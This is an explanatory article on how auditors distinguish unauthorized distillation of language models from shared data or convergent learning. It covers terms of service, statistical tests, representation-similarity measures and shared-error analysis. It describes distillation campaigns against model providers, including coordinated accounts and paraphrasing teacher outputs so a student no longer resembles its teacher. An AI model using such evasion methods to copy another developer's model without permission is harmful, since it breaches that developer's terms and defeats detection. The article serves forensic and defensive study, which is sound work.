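# Telling unauthorized distillation from convergent learning when two AI models behave alike

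## What distillation is and why resemblance does not prove it

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often distill their own large models into small, cheap ones that keep much of the original's ability. Distillation becomes contentious when a company uses a competitor's model as the teacher without permission. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this.

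An auditor, who may be the teacher's owner, a court's expert, a regulator or an outside researcher, then has to work out whether distillation happened. The auditor usually starts from a resemblance, such as the suspect model phrasing its answers like the teacher, making the same mistakes, or giving the teacher's name as its own. Distillation would explain all of these, but so would several other histories, some of them innocent. The auditor therefore needs evidence that is likely under one history and unlikely under the others.

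### How distillation works

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

The usual form of distillation has three steps, which *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. The developer sends a list of prompts to the teacher, the teacher returns an answer to each, and the developer fine-tunes a base model on the prompt-answer pairs. Fine-tuning here means continuing the base model's training until it gives the teacher's answers a higher probability than before.

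Distillation takes little equipment. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) sent 10,000 prompts (3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests) to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the replies. The fine-tuned model solved 67.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. Jiang estimates that a few thousand queries to a commercial model, costing tens of dollars, can be enough to copy a capability.

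Developers can also train on more than the finished text. In the older form of the technique, the student learns from the teacher's full token probabilities, including those of the words the teacher almost chose. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on a family of open models, has the training objective in one line. The student minimises

−Σ T(x) · log S(x)

where T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token x after the same preceding text, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A developer does not need all of them. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, kept only the most probable 0.01% of the vocabulary when distilling between Qwen3 models and saw no loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With another family, NVIDIA's Nemotron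 Nano, they had to keep 0.1%.

An outsider who distills a closed commercial model probably works from text alone. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls this sequence-level distillation, in which the student model trains on whole answers without information about the alternatives the teacher model could have produced. In the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) finds no evidence that distillers are obtaining token probabilities or full hidden reasoning from the closed American models.

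Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, are the most valuable text to distill for some tasks. When Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's replies, the student's score on MATH-500 fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, while its programming score held up. Traces can also help an auditor identify a student's teacher. In tests on models with a known history, Rawat and colleagues could no longer identify the teacher once they hid its reasoning and scored only its final answers.

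Jiang also had a second model paraphrase the teacher's replies before training. With the heaviest paraphrase, the student still reached 69.4%, slightly above the original figure. This suggests that a distiller can discard much of the teacher's wording and keep the ability, so a suspect model that sounds nothing like the teacher may still have been distilled from it. The teacher and student came from the same family, however, so the result may not hold for every pair.

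Sometimes the teacher writes none of the student's training text. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies a correction at every token. Sokhansanj adds the use of a frontier model as a judge to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Both practices count as distillation because the teacher's grades and probabilities are outputs too. A test that looks for the teacher's turns of phrase might well miss both practices.

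### When distillation is unauthorized

Distillation is a common practice. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories "routinely distill their own models" to offer customers smaller and cheaper versions. Some owners also invite others to distill their models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it expressly allowed users to distill it and published six models it had distilled from R1.

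Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's owner has forbidden it, usually in the terms of service, so the same training run can be permitted with one teacher and a breach of contract with another. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers own the text they receive but may not use it to develop competing models. They may still train a classifier for their own use, or fine-tune models that OpenAI provides. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also forbid developing models that compete with the service.

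Anthropic's rules are less clear. Its *Usage Policy* bars customers from training any AI model on outputs without prior authorization. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits tools that do not compete with Anthropic's own models, such as sentiment analysers and summarisers, but also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which covers most ways of building such a tool. An auditor who proves that a model learned from Claude, Anthropic's model, may still have to argue about whether the training broke a rule.

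"Distillation attack" is a narrower term than "unauthorized distillation". In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it means a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without its developer's authorization. A hobbyist who trains one competing chatbot on a few thousand of the model's answers breaks the developer's terms, but on far too small a scale to count as an attack in this sense.

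Sokhansanj objects to calling unauthorized distillation theft, because a distiller takes no weights or source code, copyright is a poor fit for text that no human wrote, and ordinary outputs are hardly trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. On this view, the stronger legal case concerns false identities and attempts to get round a block. The objection to the word has force, and it also affects what an audit needs to establish, because a test of the model can at best show what its developer trained it on, not how the developer obtained the text.

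### Six explanations for a resemblance

Suppose the resemblance is real and goes beyond what any two chatbots have in common. The candidates are these.

| Explanation | What happened | Where responsibility lies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct distillation | The suspect's developer queried the teacher and trained on its answers | With the developer, if the terms forbade it |
| Distillation through a third model | The developer trained on a model that had itself learned from the teacher | Depends on the third model's terms and on what the developer knew |
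| Model-written text from the web | The developer collected web pages, and the teacher had written some of them | Often with nobody in particular |
| Shared training data | Both developers used the same books, websites or datasets | No breach towards the teacher's owner |
| Copied weights | The developer started from the teacher's weights, or both models descend from a common ancestor | Depends on the licence, or on whether someone stole the weights |
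| Independent convergence | Separate training arrived at similar solutions | None |

Direct distillation, distillation through a third model and training on web text that includes the teacher's writing can all leave similar traces in the suspect model, but they differ in what its developer did. For example, a company might train a model on R1's outputs with DeepSeek's permission. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of having trained R1 partly on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other American models. If they are right, the company's model could pick up habits of Claude through R1, even though the company never opened an account with Anthropic.

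Developers have even less choice about what they take in from web text. People paste chatbot answers into forums, articles and public datasets, and a developer who gathers pages by the billion will collect some of them. OpenAI's restriction binds its customers and, through them, their end users, but someone who downloads a page is not obviously a customer or an end user. Some terms are written more broadly. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a model trained to perform like Gemma by using Gemma's outputs counts as a derivative of Gemma, even if no weights were copied. A company might also arrange for a supplier to do the querying, which Anthropic's help page also forbids. Distinguishing such an arrangement from accidental collection requires evidence about people, such as contracts, payments and messages.

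Models can also behave alike because they share training data or converge on the same solution, without either one learning from a teacher's text. Two models that both solve an equation will agree on the answer however they were trained, and two models that learned from the same encyclopedia may share its errors. Every later test depends on how much separately trained models agree, which has to be measured.

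More than one explanation can apply to the same model. According to NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, a description of the model for developers, R1's small distilled students are fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Such a student starts with one company's weights and learns behaviour from another company's model. Rawat and colleagues examined a more complicated case, a programming model called X-Coder. Its makers started with the weights of Qwen3-8B, trained the model on synthetic data from several reasoning models, including R1, and took their prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. An auditor could defend at least three answers to the question of which model X-Coder "comes from".

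### What the auditor can see

Four kinds of access matter, and they decide which of the six explanations an auditor can test.

- **Text only.** The auditor sends prompts to the suspect and reads the replies, as any customer can.
- **Token probabilities.** The auditor can also see how likely the suspect finds a given text, including text that the suspected teacher wrote. Any model with published weights allows this, and so do some commercial services.
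- **Full weights.** The auditor can compare the suspect's parameters directly with another model's, which is the natural way to look for copying.
- **The teacher owner's logs.** These are records of who sent which prompts, when, and from which accounts and addresses.

Researchers use the labels for model access inconsistently. In *Poster*, a short study of distillation tests, Chen and Du (2026) call access to text alone "black-box" and access to next-token probabilities "grey-box". Rawat and colleagues call their method black-box, although it needs the suspect model's token probabilities.

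The first three kinds are nested, since anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities and generate the text. Logs are different because they concern the teacher's customers, and only the teacher's owner holds them. They can show that somebody collected many answers, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Jiang argues that a provider cannot tell a distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic agrees that a single prompt may look harmless and relies instead on patterns across requests, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

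Patterns of API use can also mislead. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article on a German news site, recounts an anonymous post from November 2026. The poster wrote that their firm had 24 hours to prove to Anthropic that it was not distilling Claude. According to the post, the firm trained no models and suspected that its automated software tests had triggered the accusation. None of this is verified, but a test suite that sends the same batch of prompts after every change could plausibly look repetitive to the provider.

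Logs are more useful when the auditor can also test the suspect model. If the owner can identify the prompts that a suspected distiller sent, the auditor can test the suspect model on those prompts, where any trace of training should be strongest. Chen and Du assume this setup, but concede that it may be hard in practice to establish that the prompts were in the suspect model's training data.

### Null hypotheses, false positives and base rates

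A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the auditor tries to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that the developer trained the suspect model without the teacher's outputs. The auditor scores how closely the suspect follows the teacher and compares that score with the scores of innocent models. The p-value is the probability that an innocent model would score at least as high as the suspect. If the auditor flags every suspect with a p-value below 2%, the test should wrongly flag about 2% of innocent models, which is its false positive rate.

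That holds only if the innocent models in the comparison are a fair sample. Chen and Du made 50 of these, called shadow models, by fine-tuning copies of a small Llama model on reference answers from a public dataset instead of the teacher's reasoning. With 50, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/51, or about 2%, so a stricter standard of proof would require training more.

Rejecting the null hypothesis that a model was trained without the teacher's outputs does not prove that its developer distilled the teacher directly. The developer may have collected the teacher's text in a web scrape. Distillation through a third model can also produce a high score. A sound test might rule out shared data and convergence but still leave open how the teacher's outputs reached the model and who was responsible.

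The meaning of a positive test result also depends on the base rate, the share of suspected models that really are distilled. If a test catches 90% of distilled models and wrongly flags 2% of the others, its results for 1,000 suspected models can be worked out for different base rates. If one in ten is distilled, the test flags 90 of the 100 distilled models and 18 of the 900 others, so a flagged model has an 83% chance of being distilled (90 out of 108). If only one in a hundred is distilled, the test flags 9 of the 10 distilled models and about 20 of the 990 others, and the chance drops to 31%. In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds of distillation by 45 (90% divided by 2%), but the resulting odds also depend on the odds before the test.

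The choice of base rate is a matter of judgement. Sokhansanj quotes Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", which would make the chance that a given model learned from *some* competitor rather high. The chance is lower for a particular pair of teacher and suspect, which is what an accusation concerns. For an auditor who screens every new release against every well-known teacher, the base rate is probably nearer to one in a hundred. It is much higher for an auditor who begins with logs that tie the suspect's developer to a mass of suspicious queries. A second test helps only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If one test flags an innocent model because that model shares data with the teacher, another test that is sensitive to shared data will probably flag it too.

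Models that are certainly innocent are hard to find. Rawat and colleagues warn that most of the best language models may already have been distilled from one another. For their experiments, they mainly chose model families from separate American companies, where legal constraints make distillation less likely. If the supposedly innocent models were trained on the teacher's text, the auditor will set the threshold too high and miss distilled suspects. If they are less like the teacher than innocent models generally are, the threshold will be too low, and the real false positive rate will be higher than the one the auditor reports.

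## How far independently trained models form the same internal representations

Two models that behave alike may work differently inside, or separate training may have given them much the same internal workings. An auditor with the weights of both models can measure how similar they are internally. A close match would be good evidence of copying only if unrelated models usually differed inside, but in several respects they are similar.

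### Comparing two models from the inside

In machine learning, a representation is the form in which a model encodes its input for later computation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) separates this engineering sense from the philosophical one, in which a mental state is about something in the world. An audit needs only the engineering sense. A language model processes a sentence in successive stages called layers, and each layer turns the sentence into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Sentences with related meanings tend to get nearby vectors.

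To compare two models' internal representations, researchers give both models the same inputs and check whether the resulting vectors are arranged similarly relative to one another within each model. An auditor cannot compare the vectors number by number, because they may differ in length and the seventeenth number in one model has no particular connection to the seventeenth in the other.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs at once. For each model, the researcher fills in a table whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of the vectors for inputs i and j, meaning that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up. The researcher then shifts the table so that every row and column averages zero. If A and B are the two models' tables,

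CKA = Σ A(i, j) · B(i, j) / √( Σ A(i, j)² · Σ B(i, j)² )

where each sum runs over all i and j. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional to each other. Rotating all of one model's vectors together, or doubling them, makes no difference.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and looks only at which inputs lie closest together. For each of the n inputs, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each model and counts the number s(i) that appear on both lists:

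overlap = (1/n) Σ s(i) / k

A toy example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose two models represent each word by a single number.

| | cat | dog | car | bus | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models ("dog" for "cat", "bus" for "car"), so the overlap for k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the overall layout differs, with the vehicles in the middle in model A and the animals in the middle in model B. As a result, CKA, which in one dimension is the squared correlation between the two rows, is only 0.25.

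### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

In the 2015 paper *Convergent Learning*, Yixuan Li and colleagues asked whether different neural networks learn the same representations. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, credit them with methods for matching individual neurons across separately trained networks. Also in 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a small learned adapter, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to swap between networks than late ones.

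Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalized such findings in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, the photographs and sentences in the training data are the shadows, and the models come to represent the world that produced them.

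Their first experiment compared 78 image models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how many tasks each could handle and measured the neighbour overlap within each group. The more capable models resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did.

The second experiment compared image models with language models. These cannot take the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues gave the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. They then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in an image model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the image models. CLIP, a family of image models trained with captions, agreed with the language models more than the other image models did, but that advantage shrank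 after further training on image classification alone.

Huh and colleagues suggest that independently trained models form similar representations because every additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for models that can do many things. They also suggest that if one best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Neither cause requires contact between the models or their developers.

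The agreement between pictures and captions is real but small. Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with 1,024 picture-caption pairs, using the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They found an overlap of 0.135 for k = 10, meaning that a picture and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Landau and Keren argue that such evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, though even this claim is a problem for an auditor.

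### Why large models look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Raw similarity scores tend to rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated.

One reason CKA can give unrelated models a high score is width, the number d of entries in each vector. CKA in effect adds up the squared correlations between every entry of one model's vectors and every entry of the other's. With a finite number n of inputs, unrelated entries always correlate a little by chance, and because squares are never negative, these chance correlations add up instead of cancelling. For independent random vectors, the expected total is d_A · d_B / (n − 1), which leaves a score of order d/n after CKA's normalisation. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated sets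 of random 128-entry vectors would score about 0.11. In the picture-caption comparisons that Gröger and colleagues re-examined, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If one model's neighbours are unrelated to the other's, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the models' width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01.

Depth also distorts the scores, because researchers don't know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other, and they usually report the highest score among all pairs. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Under mild assumptions, this excess grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The growth is slow, but it raises the scores of deeper models, which are usually also wider.

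To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data. They keep one model's vectors in order and randomly reassign the other's, so that the vector for a picture of a bridge may now face the vector for a caption about a frog. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times, and take roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ. The corrected score is

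(observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1. In the toy example above, shuffling would give an average of 0.2 for both measures, so the CKA of 0.25 is barely above chance while the overlap of 1 is far above it.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. These figures describe how steadily similarity rises with capability, and they can be high even when the models have little in common. The researchers also found that the models placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. They therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhood relationships.

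Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for this pattern. Suppose each object has a few attributes, and a model represents the object roughly as a sum of one direction per attribute. Objects that share many attributes will then be neighbours in any good model. The exact distances depend on how much weight a model gives each attribute, which varies with training.

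In the same paper, Bangachev and colleagues question whether chance fully explains the effect of width. They argue that real representations are highly structured and that a wider model has more room to keep the directions for different attributes apart, which could make wide models truly more alike. This objection applies less to the correction than to the theory behind it, because the shuffling uses the models' actual vectors and doesn't assume that their entries are random. Still, width may also cause some real similarity.

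### The dispute over global convergence

Local agreement seemed to be the part of the convergence claim that had held up until September 2026, when You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison of neighbour overlap with CKA had mixed up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so a gap between their scores could come from either the scale they measure or their use of distances.

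You et al. therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length, and the measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Across the same design of 204 pairs, this tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. They then penalised differences in distance. When a 10% difference in the length of a shared link removed about three-fifths of its credit, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. With a penalty ten times as severe, both kept less than 6%. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances.

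The part of that conclusion about global structure is weaker than it looks. Shi, Han and colleagues pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. On the image-language pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly remeasures neighbour overlap.

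Shi and colleagues also found a weakness in the correction, which can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.21 and 0.17, so the larger model now scores as less similar. This can happen because the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that match best. The chance score for CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially, and within some model families that number grows faster than the similarity does.

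The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four families, using the best pair of layers each time.

| Language model family | Raw CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, correction never changed the sign of the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows cover only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant, but the argument about the threshold does not depend on those rows.

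Even neighbour overlap is less robust than Gröger and colleagues' results suggest. The original study trimmed extreme values from the vectors before scaling them all to the same length. With this preparation, overlap in the middle layers rose with the size of the BLOOMZ models (a correlation of 0.84). When Shi and colleagues left out the trimming, overlap fell with model size (a correlation of −0.92). An expert witness who reported only one of these figures could therefore mislead a court.

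The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in which the models look for neighbours from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the original input, so the measure tests finer distinctions. An image model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model's might be captions about the same make of car. When the researchers instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale. On either account, image and language models share broad categories but differ on the details.

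By contrast, pairs of models of the same kind, either two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two image models, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the collections of one million and 15 million. This is the relevant comparison for distillation, since teacher and suspect are normally both language models.

### Why an internal match does not show copying

The shuffling test rejects the hypothesis that two sets of vectors are unrelated. That hypothesis would be false even for two independently trained models, as long as both distinguished bridges from frogs. An auditor needs to reject a different hypothesis, that the suspect model was trained without the teacher's outputs, and shuffling does not test it.

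All 204 pairs of image and language models that You and colleagues tested had a statistically significant neighbour overlap, so anyone using the shuffling test to detect distillation would have flagged every pair. Yet several of the image models, such as DINOv2, learned from pictures alone and produce no text that a language model could have trained on.

Pairs in which one model learned from pictures and the other from sentences are the best evidence that convergence happens without copying, because distillation is a very unlikely explanation for their agreement. Overlapping sources are harder to rule out. People sort the world into the same categories in the pictures and the captions they put online, and Koepke and colleagues expect some broad agreement for that reason.

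Two language models agree much more closely, but their agreement is much harder to interpret. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of photographs and, within each category of object, compared how the models ranked the distances between descriptions. The rank correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98. When models from unconnected developers agree that closely, a distilled student's correlation with its teacher can be only slightly higher. Nobody knows how much of the agreement is convergence in the strict sense and how much comes from shared web data.

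Training on the same data can be enough to make two models' representations match, even on a large test set. Shi and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. When the researchers enlarged the test set from the captions of 256 images to those of 16,384, the neighbour overlap of these pairs barely changed, whereas for image-language pairs it fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Fine-grained agreement that persists on a large test set is therefore not evidence of distillation. CLIP's closer agreement with language models similarly suggests that a shared source of training signal raises the score.

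A test for copying would need a different comparison group, made up of pairs of language models with no teacher-student connection and matched as closely as possible to the suspect and teacher in size, architecture, date and training data. The auditor would check whether the suspect and teacher are more alike than nearly all of these pairs. Shadow models could form the group for small models, but for large ones the auditor would have to use existing models, which may themselves have been distilled from others. The auditor would also need to fix the layers, the preparation of the vectors, the number of inputs and k before seeing any scores. A version of CKA that removes the chance component from each pair of layers would be safer than the raw score. In Shi and colleagues' tests, shuffling changed the corrected version's trends by 0.06 or less.

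Testing models on rare inputs might also help distinguish distillation from convergent learning. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, and found more agreement on common English words than on rare ones. They attribute this to training data, which contains more examples of common words. If they are right, independently trained models should differ most on rare material, and an unusually close match there would be stronger evidence of distillation. This finding doesn't show whether a student model matches its teacher on rare inputs.

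### Similar outputs with different internals

A high similarity score can lead to a false accusation. A low score would clear the suspect only if a student that learns a teacher's behaviour also takes on its representations.

There is a mathematical result that points this way. Many models, including language models, compute the probability of an output y after an input x from the inner product of two vectors, f(x) for the input and g(y) for the output:

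p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. If two such models have vectors of the same length and assign exactly the same probabilities everywhere, then, under a mild condition on the variety of their vectors, one model's f is the other's after an invertible linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch. Identical behaviour implies essentially the same final representation.

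Real student models only approximate their teachers' output probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a close approximation does not guarantee similar internal representations. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are equal. For example, an image classifier might be almost certain that a picture shows a truck. How it divides the remaining probability between "ship" and "horse" hardly affects the divergence, but it reflects where truck pictures lie in the model's internal representation. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models with different internal arrangements and then made both models increasingly certain. The divergence between them fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure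 of linear similarity that would be 1 for a perfect match never rose above 0.001.

Something similar also happens in ordinary training. When the researchers trained the same image classifier twice, pictures of trucks lay between cars and ships in one version and between cars and horses in the other. The two versions had nearly the same test error but a linear similarity of only 0.55. Each representation had only two numbers, which leaves little room to arrange ten categories, and the classifiers' output probabilities were not especially close. In the same group's other experiments, wider networks ended up more alike, so the effect may be weaker in large models.

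In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of distilling a model. Some students minimised the KL divergence from their teacher, and others matched its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Logit matching preserved more of the teacher's internal structure. Students trained on KL divergence could reproduce the teacher's predictions and still lose distinctions that a simple linear classifier could read from the teacher's vectors.

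A small divergence does limit the difference in logits if no output ever has a probability below some floor τ (unrelated to the threshold above):

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 · (log τ)² / τ) · KL

The limit is too loose to be useful for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the limit multiplies the divergence by more than 23 million.

Training on text sampled from the teacher amounts, on average, to minimising the KL divergence. A company that distills a closed model from its written answers is therefore using an objective that doesn't guarantee the student will copy the teacher's internals. A student built on a Qwen model also starts with Qwen's representations, and a few thousand examples may not change them much.

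Students often fail to match even the teacher's outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture, so a perfect match was possible. A very small network trained on handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images once it had enough examples. A larger network, trained on photographs in 100 categories, agreed with its teacher far less often, even when the researchers added artificial images to its training data. More recent experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) linked the benefits of distillation on small datasets to closer agreement with the teacher, but agreement never reached 100%.

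Both studies measured predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues examined only the final representation of fairly small classifiers. This work does not establish how far a large language model's internal representations move towards those of a teacher when it learns from the teacher's text. Until someone measures that on models with a known history, an auditor should not treat a low similarity score as proof that a model was not distilled.

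Accurate models often agree with each other, whatever their history. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student for each original student, in exactly the same way but from an unrelated teacher. If both students matched the original teacher equally well, the match came from general competence. An auditor could use the same control by training a shadow model from the suspect model's own base model on another company's answers. The evidence would be how much more closely the suspect model resembles the alleged teacher than the shadow model does.

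## Shared answers, shared mistakes and false self-identification as evidence

Most public accusations of distillation rest on what a model writes, because anyone with an account can collect it. The usual evidence is that two models give the same answers, make the same mistakes or write in the same style, or that one of them introduces itself by the other's name. Researchers have found that models from different companies agree often enough that many suspicious-looking resemblances are ordinary.

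### Why accurate models agree

Agreement is easiest to measure on multiple-choice tests, because every reply is one of a few options. But raw agreement is a poor measure, because two models that each answer 90% of the questions correctly must both be right on at least 80% of them, even if they never fail on the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

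CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and "expected" is the share on which two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If the models have accuracies a and b and each question has m options,

expected = a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b) / (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the m − 1 wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a model that gives an answer 99% probability from one that gives it 51%.

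Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. They both fail on 50 questions, and on 40 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| | Expected from independent models | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Same wrong answer | 3 | 40 |
| Different answers | 187 | 110 |

The models share about twelve times as many wrong answers as chance would produce, although their total agreement of 89% is only slightly above the expected 81.3%. CAPA is (0.89 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.41.

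Shared mistakes are stronger evidence when few other models make them. Suppose a student model repeats a mistake of its teacher half the time. If 40% of unrelated models make the same mistake, finding it in the suspect model multiplies the odds of distillation by only 1.25 (50% divided by 40%). If 1% of them make it, the odds are multiplied by 50. An auditor can't multiply these factors across many questions as if they were independent, because one common source, such as a popular web page with a wrong formula, can produce dozens of matching mistakes.

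A positive CAPA score is not evidence of copying either. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a well-designed one will mislead many models. Sometimes the answer key is wrong, and two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error. Models may also prefer certain positions in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for this position preference by shuffling each model's own wrong answers to estimate chance agreement. It compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All three Claude models still shared more wrong answers with GPT-4.1 than expected by chance, and the difference was significant for two of them (p = 0.003 and 0.005). But shuffling across questions doesn't correct for a wrong option that is especially tempting on a particular question, so the excess may come from the questions themselves.

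### Shared mistakes across companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared mistakes. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face data, where choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on Helm, where random choice would give 33%. Nearly every pair exceeded the random rate.

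Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which features of a pair were associated with more agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average models. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more mistakes than two average models from the same company.

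Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer, both failed on about 22% of the Helm questions, roughly 3,100 of them, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of these (99.87%). Two closely related Llama models on the same leaderboard matched on only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking text-unicorn and Palmyra. Convergence is very unlikely to explain such close agreement, and so is ordinary distillation, since students usually copy their teachers much less exactly. A shared underlying model or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records would explain it better.

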